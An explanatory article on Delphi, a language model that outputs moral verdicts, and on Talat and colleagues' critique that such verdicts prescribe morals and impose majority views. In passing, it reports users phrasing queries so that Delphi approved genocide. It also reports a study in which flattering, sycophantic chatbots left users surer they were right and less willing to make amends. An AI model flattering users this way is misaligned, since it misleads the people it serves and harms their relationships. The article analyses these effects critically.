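# "A Word on Machine Ethics": the critique of Delphi by Talat and colleagues

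## Delphi and the response to it

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict on it, such as "it's wrong". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, its makers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), present it as a description of what people believe about right and wrong. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reply that a machine that gives moral verdicts prescribes morals whatever its makers intend. They also argue that it presents the common view as the correct one and closes off the debate that ethics depends on.

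Both papers belong to machine ethics, the study of whether machines can take moral considerations into account and whether anyone should build them to do so. Much of the earlier work in the field was an attempt to program a few general principles into machines. Delphi's makers, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington, instead trained a model on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments, an approach they trace to the philosopher John Rawls. They give two reasons. The first is that AI systems handle abstract rules poorly when they conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your loved ones" sometimes do. The second is that humanity has not agreed on the principles of morality, so scientists who chose some to program in would be imposing their own.

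The dispute over Delphi depends on the difference between descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right or wrong, and normative (or prescriptive) ethics, which concerns what people ought to do. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with "people think abandoning babies is bad", which is a fact about opinion, and "abandoning babies is bad", which is a claim about the act itself. They also warn that social scientists use "normative" to describe whatever most people do. In that sense, smoking in enclosed spaces was once normative in much of the world. The dispute over Delphi uses the philosophical sense. A verdict like "it's wrong" is phrased as a normative claim, but Delphi's makers ask readers to take it as a report of what people would say.

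### How Delphi works

Delphi's training data is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, people paid small sums to label or write data online. The team produced almost all of it by converting five existing datasets to one format.

| Source | What Delphi's makers took from it | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Crowdworkers' "rules of thumb" about situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories | 1,449,134 |
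| Moral Stories | A moral and an immoral action for each of several thousand short stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with a judgment of which is less ethical | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, with labels for offensive or lewd content | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short everyday scenarios that its creators chose for being uncontroversial | 20,948 |

A rule of thumb has two parts, an action ("running the blender at 5am") and a judgment ("it's rude"). The conversion makes the action the input and the judgment the answer. It then presents each action as both a statement and a question, with and without the surrounding situation. The team also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that the model would not depend on one wording. For another 478,000 items, they paired whole rules, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others",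 with reversed versions, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The model has to agree with the original rule and reject the reversed one.

Because of all this rephrasing, the number of separate human judgments behind the Norm Bank is several times smaller than its total of 1.7 million items. Social Chemistry, which contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, is the source of 1.45 million of those items, or about 85 percent.

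The model itself began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Researchers at the Allen Institute had already trained T5 further on six sets of questions about everyday common sense, which produced a model called Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Unicorn on the Norm Bank, that is, continued its training on the new examples, for about 72 hours. Talat and colleagues write down the objective that such training presumably follows. If s is the description of a situation and j the human judgment attached to it, the training adjusts the model so as to make

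−Σ log p(j | s)

as small as possible, where p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives to judgment j on reading s, and the sum runs over all the examples. In words, the model loses points whenever it finds the crowdworker's actual answer improbable. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right.

Delphi works in three modes. In free-form mode it reads a description or a question and returns a class (positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the person) along with a few words of its own, such as "it's rude". In yes/no mode it reads a moral statement, for instance "women cannot be scientists", and agrees or disagrees. The comparison mode takes two actions and picks the more acceptable one; Jiang and colleagues later said that this was not an intended use. The example that both sides reproduce comes from free-form mode:

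| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| killing a bear | it's wrong |
| killing a bear to save a child | it's okay |
| killing a bear to please a child | it's wrong |

The series matters to Delphi's makers because a rule like "killing is wrong" gives the wrong answer in the middle case, and a model that only reacted to the word "child" would give the same answer in the last two.

### What the accuracy figures mean

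The headline result is that Delphi judges unseen examples correctly 92.8% of the time. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describe this as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The detailed results show that it is a slightly looser measure, the average of two human ratings, 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes/no answers. Each rating is the share of Delphi's written answers that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible. A rater can find "it's rude" plausible where the original label was "it's wrong". The middle columns below show agreement with the labels themselves, all in per cent.

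| Model | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, bad or not bad | Yes/no | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3 without examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 | – |

The 80.4% is Delphi's score on the most demanding measure. When the researchers merged "positive" with "discretionary", the score rose to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of Delphi's errors in free-form mode come from confusing "good" with "up to you". It confuses bad with not bad much less often.

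GPT-3, the comparison model, is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020. "With 30 examples" means that the researchers put 30 solved cases before each question. GPT-3's 60.2% without examples is an average of two label-matching scores, while Delphi's 92.8% is based on human ratings, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Delphi's average on the same two label-matching scores would be about 95.8%, so the mismatch does not exaggerate its lead. GPT-3's 82.8% with examples is based on human ratings and is ten percentage points below Delphi's score.

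Delphi's lead may partly reflect its familiarity with the kind of items in the test, because the test and training examples come from the same datasets. Delphi had seen well over a million items with the same phrasing, kinds of situation and labelling habits as the test, while GPT-3 had seen at most 30. Those 30 raised GPT-3's yes/no score from 68.1% to 82.2%, probably by showing it what kind of answer was wanted rather than by teaching it much about morality. The same doubt applies to the newer comparison in the 2025 Delphi article, which reports scores of 79.5% for GPT-4 and 79.4% for GPT-3.5, both without examples, and concludes that general training to respect human values does not enable a model to predict moral judgments fully. All of these rival models were superseded long ago, and the figures don't measure the models of late 2026.

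To see how much the amount of data matters, the team trained T5-large, a smaller version of T5, on different shares of the Norm Bank. The model reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of the training data and 93.2% with all of it, so most of the score came from a small part of the examples. The team also tested Delphi on 259 situations from outside the Norm Bank, which they wrote by hand, adding context step by step as in the bear series. Delphi scored 88.7%. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3 here, but that is over GPT-3 with 30 examples. GPT-3 did better with three examples, scoring 75.4%, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points.

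### The public demo

The Allen Institute put Delphi online on 14 October 2021 under the name Ask Delphi. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported three million unique queries within a few weeks, and the total had passed four million by the following summer. Many visitors tried to make the model fail, and succeeded. Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but users found that it rated genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". Jiang and colleagues list similar failures. Delphi rated genocide "okay" if it created jobs, and torturing a cat okay if others did not see it. It rated practising drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. They explain that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can reverse the verdict on a terrible one. GeekWire put Delphi's accuracy "in the wild" at a little over 80%, against 92.1% in the laboratory. That gap is about what one would expect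 when a model's test set resembles its training set more than it resembles the public's questions.

Some of the stir came less from particular verdicts than from many visitors' belief that the institute was building a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, the project's senior researcher, called this "an irrational response" and compared Delphi's training to teaching a child right from wrong. The team added filters to correct the output and added disclaimers, one of which told visitors not to use the output as advice for humans. They also had crowdworkers check and correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public and trained an improved model, Delphi+, on the results.

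Crowdworkers, not Reddit's users, made the judgments in the Norm Bank, but many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, and Delphi's training used those situations as context. GeekWire was therefore wrong to call it a misunderstanding that Reddit texts had gone into the Norm Bank.

### The critique and its two versions

Talat and colleagues set the embarrassing outputs aside and argue that a model like Delphi would be "unsafe at any accuracy", so filters and better data would not answer their objections. Zeerak Talat was at Simon Fraser University in Canada, Hagen Blix at New York University, Josef Valvoda and Maya Indira Ganesh at Cambridge, Ryan Cotterell at ETH Zürich and Adina Williams at Facebook AI Research. Most of the six work in linguistics or in Delphi's own field, natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language. Ganesh had written on the ethics of driverless-car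 crashes. The criticism therefore came largely from inside the field, though one complaint was that Delphi's 2021 draft represented almost only the views of computer scientists. The revised draft added a philosopher, Regina Rini, as an author, and the 2025 article added Sydney Levine, who works on moral psychology.

The critique exists in two versions that differ in substance. The preprint of 7 November 2021, subtitled "A Response to Jiang et al. (2021)", is an audit of one system. Talat and colleagues note in passing that many of the same issues would apply to the ETHICS work of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who had built one of Delphi's source datasets and trained models on it. They also devote a section to the word "diverse", which they count 16 times in the Delphi draft. They consider whether it refers to moral views, annotators or examples, and find little evidence for the first two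 and only a weak case for the third.

That section is gone from the version that appeared at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2022. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) use Delphi as a case study to criticize the general task of generating moral verdicts from text. They now also criticize Hendrycks and colleagues by name, and their conclusion is stronger. The preprint had called it "deeply flawed" to train a morality model "on crowd-sourced data with no ethical framework", a criticism that might not apply to a model with a framework. The ETHICS dataset does have one, since it sorts most of its cases by schools of ethical thought such as utilitarianism. The NAACL paper drops the qualification and calls the task "inherently incompatible with the social project of ethics". The preprint had also said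 that moral judgments are of no inherent use unless someone can hold the judge to account, and the NAACL paper adds that such unaccountable judgments are dangerous.

The broader claim, that no such model could be compatible with ethics, is more interesting and harder to establish. Evidence about a single dataset can support an audit of Delphi, but the broader claim requires an argument about what ethics is, one that would hold even with better data or a more varied crowd. Dropping the section on diversity fits that change of aim, because developers could answer a complaint about too little diversity by collecting more diverse data.

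Delphi's developers posted their first draft, "Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms", in October 2021, and Talat and colleagues answered it with a preprint in November. Both sides published revisions in July 2022, each responding to the other's draft from the previous autumn. In the NAACL paper, for instance, Talat and colleagues attack the claim that Delphi is "the first unified model of descriptive ethics", which is the October wording. By July, the revised Delphi paper described the model as following a "largely" descriptive framework. It also had a new section of replies to critics, which cites the November preprint but could not address the stronger conclusion that Talat and colleagues published the same month as the revision.

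The 2025 Delphi article cites the NAACL paper in a sentence on the view that putting human moral values into machines is "a fool's errand". It answers that legal systems, anthropology and psychology show important similarities in people's moral systems, enough for some optimism that machines can learn what is widely shared.

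## The training data and the step from predicting judgments to prescribing them

A model can learn what people's moral systems have in common only from data that record moral judgments. Talat and colleagues point out that many of Delphi's verdicts are not moral judgments. Delphi rated "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" as bad, but doing this is unwise rather than unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which is a rule of one church, and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, which is a medical question on which doctors disagree. In the NAACL version, Talat and colleagues add a political example: Delphi called cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible".

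Jiang and colleagues reply in their 2025 article that they chose a broad scope on purpose. They cite the philosopher Stephen Stich and others, who argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from conventional ones such as table manners. Psychologists had often drawn that line by asking whether people think a rule would still hold if an authority lifted it, but Stich and the others argue that people's judgments don't divide so neatly.

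This reply covers the Mormon's coffee and perhaps the flag. It doesn't cover the soy milk, because the allergic drinker breaks no norm of either sort, yet the 2025 article includes that case among its sample predictions. Delphi also appears to miss the difference ordinary people see between breaking a convention and doing wrong. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd behaviour that breaks a convention, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people aged 18 to 40 had given such behaviour an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi rated 11 of the 16 as wrong, including the ketchup, and none as discretionary. A model that is supposed to describe people's views should reproduce this difference, even if philosophers can't define it. Delphi's labels probably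 contribute to the problem, since a single negative class has to cover "it's rude", "it's dangerous" and "it's wrong".

### Text in place of situations

Many of Delphi's inputs are questions with "should". The linguist Angelika Kratzer showed that the meaning of such verbs depends on a background that speakers often leave unstated. Talat and colleagues give the example "should I do my homework?" The answer may depend on what the student wants, what would serve the student's goals, or what the rules require. They say only the last could count as an ethical question. Delphi has no way to find out which one the user means.

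The 2021 preprint adds that nobody yet knew whether any neural network could handle the ambiguities of ordinary language. It quotes Jacob Eisenstein, a researcher in language processing, who thought that models had to master linguistic ambiguity before anyone could ask how they handle ethical ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi did have trouble with ambiguous idioms, rating telling someone to "break a leg" as rude and being "all eyes and ears" as bad.

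This doubt is out of date as a claim about neural networks in general. Current language models explain idioms and can list the different readings of the homework question, and a chatbot can ask the user which one they meant. Delphi's format was a separate limitation, because it only allowed Delphi to give a verdict, not to ask a question in return.

However, better language skills do not supply facts that the writer left out. One of the Delphi draft's examples, "Stealing money if you are bored", omits who is stealing, from whom and how much. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, in which people made different choices in moral dilemmas depending on whether they read them as text or acted them out in virtual reality. Given this result, Delphi can claim to describe only people's reactions to short texts. Those reactions aren't necessarily worse guides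 to right and wrong, since a person may well judge more fairly at a distance than in the middle of a crisis.

Talat and colleagues also argue that the training method needs a representative sample of all the situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear what would make a sample representative. Pollsters can check a sample of voters against the census, but no comparable record of moral situations exists. This objection applies to any model trained this way, though how much it matters in practice depends on how well the model performs on cases unlike its training data, which researchers can measure.

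### Whose judgments these are

Talat and colleagues had found little evidence that the people behind the Norm Bank were diverse, and there are now figures to go by. The revised paper by Jiang and colleagues collects what the creators of the source datasets had reported about their crowdworkers:

| Dataset | White | Women | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 55% | 137 workers; 94% had spent ten or more years in the US |
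| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 82% | 55% | Average age 36 |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 49% | 98.5% in the US; just over half had at least a bachelor's degree |
| ETHICS, Scruples | – | – | No figures |

The Norm Bank draws so heavily on Social Chemistry that most of its items go back to the opinions of 137 people, who wrote about 2,100 rules of thumb each on average. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues say that the judgments come primarily from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They collected no information on the age or gender of the people who rated Delphi's answers for the accuracy score.

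Talat and colleagues note that demographic figures are only an indirect guide to moral views. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, tested Delphi more directly, with three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They expected its answers to resemble those of young, English-speaking North Americans.

People answer the questionnaires on a scale of agreement, but Delphi outputs only good, bad or neutral, so the researchers adapted the questions. For a statement such as "an action is right if it is socially accepted", they wrote ten versions. Five tested whether Delphi would call the action right or wrong, and five tested whether it would treat social acceptance as relevant. Each answer earned one point, no points, or half a point if it was neutral, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. Delphi agreed with every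 concrete statement in one questionnaire, such as "I am proud of my country's history", so they measured how consistently it rejected milder opposites, such as "sometimes I am not proud of my country's history".

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Whether people base morality on individual rights, on the group or on religion and purity | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
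| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The weight of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Concern for everyone's welfare equally, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good | Full agreement with equal concern, none with harm for the greater good |

Studies of people associate this pattern with the young, the educated and the politically liberal, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of the kind of people who supplied most of the labels. Delphi's verdicts do not show the diversity of opinion that the Norm Bank was meant to contain. On abortion, which divides Americans, an early version of the demo answered "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable", with no indication in either case that many Americans disagree.

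The match with young liberals is suggestive but inexact. None of the source datasets recorded its workers' politics, so the political comparison relies on studies of crowdworkers in general. Delphi's answers also changed with the wording. It scored 10 out of 10 for the idea that an action in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong, but 3.5 for the same idea about a religious tradition. Fraser and colleagues also tested Delphi on five stories of harmless but disgusting acts, including one about a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it. People whose ethics centres on autonomy and harm tend not to condemn such acts, but Delphi rated all five as wrong. Together with the ketchup result, this suggests that Delphi rated much unusual behaviour as wrong regardless of its crowdworkers' moral outlook. The questionnaires are still good evidence against calling Delphi a model of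 American morality in general.

### The argument that Delphi prescribes

A larger and more varied crowd could reduce those problems. Talat and colleagues have another argument that would apply even if the data were a perfect sample of human opinion. In outline:

1. A moral judgment says how an action or a state of the world ought to be.
2. Delphi outputs a moral judgment for any description that a user enters.
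3. Delphi therefore prescribes, whatever its makers intend.

Talat and colleagues accept that a good collection of judgments might be useful for descriptive ethics, although its makers would then have to justify it by comparing it with surveys, ethnography and behavioural experiments. They object when developers use the collection to generate verdicts.

As evidence, Talat and colleagues cite the Delphi draft's descriptions of the Norm Bank as a "moral textbook" for teaching machines and of Delphi as able to "reason about equity and inclusion". They respond that "descriptive models do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions". In their 2021 preprint, they also note that the last of the draft's four stages for a machine ethics system is called "Judge", and that three of the Delphi researchers had bolded the sample answers they considered approximately correct, including the advice against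 coffee in pregnancy.

The bold type is better evidence than the word "textbook", which may be only a metaphor for training data, and a purely descriptive model needs training data too. But if Delphi only describes opinion, an answer is correct when it matches what people think, and the way to find that out is to ask them. Researchers who mark answers by their own judgment are checking something else. The later papers are more careful about this, though not entirely. Jiang and colleagues still wrote in 2022 that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment", but in 2025 they write that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The 2025 article also still uses the word "textbook", and concludes that developers need to teach AI systems explicitly with moral textbooks.

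Other papers have drawn similar criticism. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that 61 did not define their ethical terms. They list eleven papers that claim a basis in descriptive or applied ethics but, in their view, make normative judgments when their models rate new situations. The list includes the Delphi draft and the papers behind three of Delphi's source datasets.

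The number of papers on the list doesn't settle whether the argument is sound, because Vida and colleagues share the assumption that a model judges a new case when it predicts a verdict on it. That assumption is open to doubt, since a pollster who forecasts how an unpolled town will vote isn't telling the town how to vote. The second premise has the same weakness. "Outputs a moral judgment" is plainly true if it means that Delphi produces a sentence that would be a moral judgment if a person sincerely said it. But the conclusion needs the stronger reading, that Delphi makes the judgment. This reading is hard for Talat and colleagues to defend, since they also hold that language models have no communicative intent. If so, any prescribing must come from how readers take the words or from the people who publish them.

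### The comparison with opinion surveys

Jiang and colleagues answer the argument by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked thousands of people for their moral views and reported the dominant answers by country. The survey's content is moral, but its function is not to create or reinforce norms, and the social scientists who run it would probably insist that they don't endorse the views they report. Jiang and colleagues ask readers to interpret Delphi's outputs the same way. Claiming that everyone ought to follow the dominant opinion would require further arguments, which they neither offer nor accept.

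The survey is a fair example of descriptive ethics, and Vida and colleagues also use it as one. But its results are statements like "60% of respondents call this wrong", whereas Delphi's output is "it's wrong", and either can be true when the other is false. Someone who thinks the act is fine can accept the first without changing their mind, but has to reject the second. The survey results also include who answered and how many disagreed. Delphi's verdict omits this information, and often concerns a situation no one has ever been asked about.

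Much of the dispute is easier to settle if one distinguishes between the content of Delphi's output, its makers' intentions and the output's effect on readers.

Talat and colleagues are right about what the output means, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the page doesn't change the meaning of "it's wrong". But developers could fix this by having the interface display "most of our crowdworkers would probably call this wrong", which is only a prediction about opinion. Talat and colleagues accept that the probabilities of a well-trained model might, at best, resemble the results of a poll of the same population. So their argument succeeds against Delphi as released, but not against every model that predicts moral judgments.

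Delphi's makers, Jiang and colleagues, reject its use as a moral authority or a source of advice for people, but they recommend it as a guide for other machines. In one experiment, a language model wrote a story one sentence at a time, offering five candidates for each sentence. Delphi scored the candidates, and the program kept one of those Delphi rated most morally acceptable. Human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair than those produced without Delphi. Here the prediction of what people would approve of decides what the machine does, so it works as a standard even though no human takes advice from it.

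### What moral verdicts do to readers

Talat and colleagues also say that a model of this kind cannot avoid "creating and reinforcing norms". This is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs evidence about readers. In support of it, the revised Delphi paper by Jiang and colleagues cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri for the finding that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. If that is right, even a neutral report of opinion can strengthen the norm it reports, and rewording Delphi's verdicts would not remove the effect. The World Values Survey would presumably have some similar influence.

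Experiments with chatbots show that moral advice from a machine can change people's judgments. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, participants read advice from ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but the result is more about how people respond to advice than about the model.

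Delphi's verdicts may influence people as much as ChatGPT's advice did, even though only ChatGPT gave reasons. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants followed advice without an argument as readily as advice with one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human adviser. They suspect that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

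Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts closer to everyday life in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

These results support Talat and colleagues on the effect of moral verdicts and weaken the comparison with a survey that merely reports. They don't establish the whole claim, because the experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading the advice, whereas a group shares a norm over time. None of the experiments tested Delphi itself, whose visitors often came to make it fail and may have been harder to persuade. The influence doesn't depend on the makers' intentions, so sincerely stating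 that Delphi is only descriptive doesn't prevent it.

### The human-rights test

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 sentence patterns based on the declaration, such as "{people} have the right to equal pay for equal work", and filled each with 213 groups, including women, homeless people and people from Norway. This produced 8,094 sentences. They counted every answer that denied a group its rights as an error, then repeated the test with "should have the right" in place of "have the right". The table gives the error rates in per cent for Delphi and for Delphi+, the version they trained further on corrected answers to the public's questions.

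| Sentences | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, "have the right" | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| All groups, "should have the right" | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Social and economic groups, "have" | 6.07 | 2.02 |
| Continents of origin, "have" | 2.96 | 2.30 |
| Religions, "have" | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Delphi made about 105 errors with the first wording, and Delphi+ made about 55. The errors most affected poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Delphi made none for gender or sexual orientation. The rise for religions is one extra error among 456 sentences. These low rates don't show that Delphi was nearly free of prejudice, because the sentences repeat well-known principles in formal language, and prejudice is more likely to appear in everyday cases.

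Some of the answers counted as errors may be accurate descriptions. For the pattern "{people} are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", the test counts only a negative answer as correct, whatever the group, but the sentence is true of many people in some countries. Jiang and colleagues recognize this tension and suggest that the wording without "should" leads Delphi to reflect the world as it is. Even the version with "should" measures agreement with the declaration, not with the crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers were prejudiced against homeless people, a perfectly accurate model of their opinions would reproduce the prejudice and so fail the test.

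Treating such an answer as a mistake requires a view about what is right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "prescriptive top-down constraints" in evaluating Delphi, and call their aims primarily descriptive, with some allowance for counteracting social bias. They thereby concede part of the critics' case, since a team that corrects a model to fit human rights is no longer just recording what people think, but they don't concede that every verdict is a prescription.

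Delphi+ is a less clear case than the test. The team chose the additional questions, of which 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities, but crowdworkers again supplied the answers. Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation of a top-down measure because the choice of questions served a goal of justice. One could also defend it as a way to describe the crowd's views more accurately. If the Norm Bank had too few examples about homeless people, Delphi's answers about them may have been guesses, and asking the crowd more questions would help. That defence would fail if the crowd's answers were prejudiced. The team would then have to choose between describing those views accurately and following the declaration. It counted any denial of rights as an error, which suggests that it would follow the declaration.

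## Averaging moral judgments and handling disagreement

Prejudice shared by most of a crowd is also central to an argument that Talat and colleagues call "the tyranny of the mean". They start from a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Individual guesses varied, but their mean came very close to the true weight. Asking a crowd works for this kind of question because the ox has a definite weight that a scale can measure. Talat and colleagues say that moral questions have no single answer that anyone could verify in the same way. In their view, assuming otherwise is a category error that leads developers to treat the average opinion as the correct one.

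Talat and colleagues give examples of common opinion that was, or still is, badly wrong. In some parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn to approve of discrimination against Roma. Many Americans accepted slavery in the 19th century and homophobia in the 20th. The paper also quotes John Stuart Mill, who observed that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age can become "so palpable an absurdity" that later generations can't imagine how anyone found it credible. Talat and colleagues expect later generations to judge today's opinions the same way.

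These cases show that a popular verdict can be wrong, so popularity is a poor test of correctness. If anything, they suggest that moral questions do have answers, because saying that most people were wrong about slavery seems to imply that there was a right answer.

### What the training does with disagreement

The word "mean" suggests that Delphi blends people's judgments, but it doesn't. Suppose that 60% of people would call some action "wrong" and 40% would call it "okay", and let q be the probability that the model gives to "wrong". With the training objective that Talat and colleagues write down, known as cross-entropy, the average loss per judgment is

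−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where 0.6/q equals 0.4/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.6.

| Probability the model gives to "wrong" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The training therefore penalizes a model for being too sure of the majority view, and an ideal model would reproduce the 60–40 split. The minority view disappears later, when the system has to give one answer. If it gives the most likely one, as classifiers normally do, it returns "wrong" every time, just as it would if 99% of people thought so. With three possible answers, the result may not be a majority view, so "tyranny of the most common answer" would be a more accurate name for the problem. If 40% say "bad", 35% say "it's up to you" and 25% say "good", the system returns "bad", although 60% of people disagree.

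Delphi's makers could have shown more than one answer, since they used its separate scores for positive, neutral and negative when choosing sentences for stories. But Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) explain in *SCRUPLES* that such scores don't directly measure how many people would give each answer. A probability of 0.5 can mean that people are almost certainly evenly split, or that they probably agree but it is uncertain on which answer. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their models to separate the two cases, so that the output shows how likely each possible split of opinion is.

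Scruples, one of Delphi's source datasets, contains 32,766 personal stories from Reddit with 626,714 judgments of who was in the wrong. The task was to predict how the community had divided, and in most of the comparisons, models trained on all the votes did this better than models trained only on the majority's answer. Delphi's makers took only the pairs of actions from Scruples and left out the stories with their divided votes. Giving a single verdict was therefore a design choice, and Le Bras and Choi, who worked on Scruples and later on Delphi, had already tried an alternative.

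In their 2021 preprint, Talat and colleagues mistakenly state that three crowdworkers assessed each example and that their majority vote became the "gold label", the answer that counts as correct. If that were true, minority judgments would have been missing from the training data too. But in the revised Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues explain that the Norm Bank took its labels unchanged from the source datasets. The three-person votes were used only to assess Delphi's outputs, on samples of 1,000 examples for each of its two main modes. The NAACL version of the critique no longer contains the mistake. For Delphi+, the team collected answers from at least three people per question and deliberately kept differing answers.

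Some disagreement was also missing from the data because of how the source datasets were made. ETHICS left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing. In Moral Stories, crowdworkers wrote one action that followed a given norm and one that broke it, so the labels came from the writing task and not from a vote on the actions. Even a model that matched the Norm Bank perfectly would therefore underestimate how much people disagree.

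Majority votes also affect what counts as success. Delphi's headline accuracy is measured against a two-of-three vote among raters, so a model gets the best score by siding with the majority, however strongly the third rater objects. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues use the majority among five annotators for one of their tests. They say accuracy helps to show which model "best reflects average human judgement, especially in morally ambiguous cases", although a majority vote leaves out the most disagreement in those cases.

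The critics' argument still holds after these corrections, but it applies to Delphi's output and scoring rather than its cross-entropy training. Giving one verdict and scoring it against a majority imposes the majority's view. Showing the percentages would solve that problem but not the one Mill raised, since an accurate poll in an age that accepted slavery would have reported wide approval of it.

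### Marbles in a jar

Jiang and colleagues have a better defence of combining many people's judgments than the critics allow. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is often close. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, combining many people's moral judgments may approach them in the same way. If there are none, the judgments are still raw material from which people construct a morality. They say their method is compatible with both views and don't choose between them.

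The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, showed when a majority can be expected to find the truth. Suppose three people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So the group is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any of its members. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35.2% of the time, and in a group of 101 only about 2%. A larger group is more reliable only if its members tend to be right.

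Shared prejudice can break both of the theorem's conditions. People who grew up with the same contempt for Roma are likely to be wrong more often than not about how to treat them, and their opinions aren't independent. If three voters took their view from the same source, their majority would be no more reliable than that source. Averaging works on marbles because some people guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, but a prejudice skews most people's judgments in the same direction. Most of Delphi's crowdworkers were white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues similarly warn elsewhere in the paper that a model of crowdsourced morality is open to "systemic, shared prejudices".

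The ox argument can be restated without settling whether moral truths exist. Anyone who doubts a crowd's estimate of the marbles in a jar can count them. But checking whether a crowd is right about morality more than half the time would require moral judgments from another source, and people could dispute those too. Even if the theorem applies to ethics, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a large majority is strong evidence for a view or against it.

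Talat and colleagues go further when they call the comparison a category error, which takes a side in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Some realists, called naturalists, believe that people can investigate moral facts much as scientists investigate other facts. A naturalist could call the ox a poor comparison because moral facts are harder to measure, but wouldn't call it a category error. Other realists think that moral truths are more like those of mathematics. They would agree that no scale can check moral truths, but could still treat many people's careful judgments as evidence. These views may be mistaken, but Talat and colleagues don't argue against them.

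### Contradictory judgments

Talat and colleagues also object to Delphi's makers presenting the diversity of their data as a strength. Conflicting judgments are what one would expect in a description of opinion, they say, but in a normative system such judgments are "simply incommensurable". Wanting diverse judgments as the basis for such a system would amount to wanting an ideal ethical model that contradicts itself. (Philosophers usually call values incommensurable when no common scale can rank them. Talat and colleagues seem to mean that conflicting judgments can't all be correct.)

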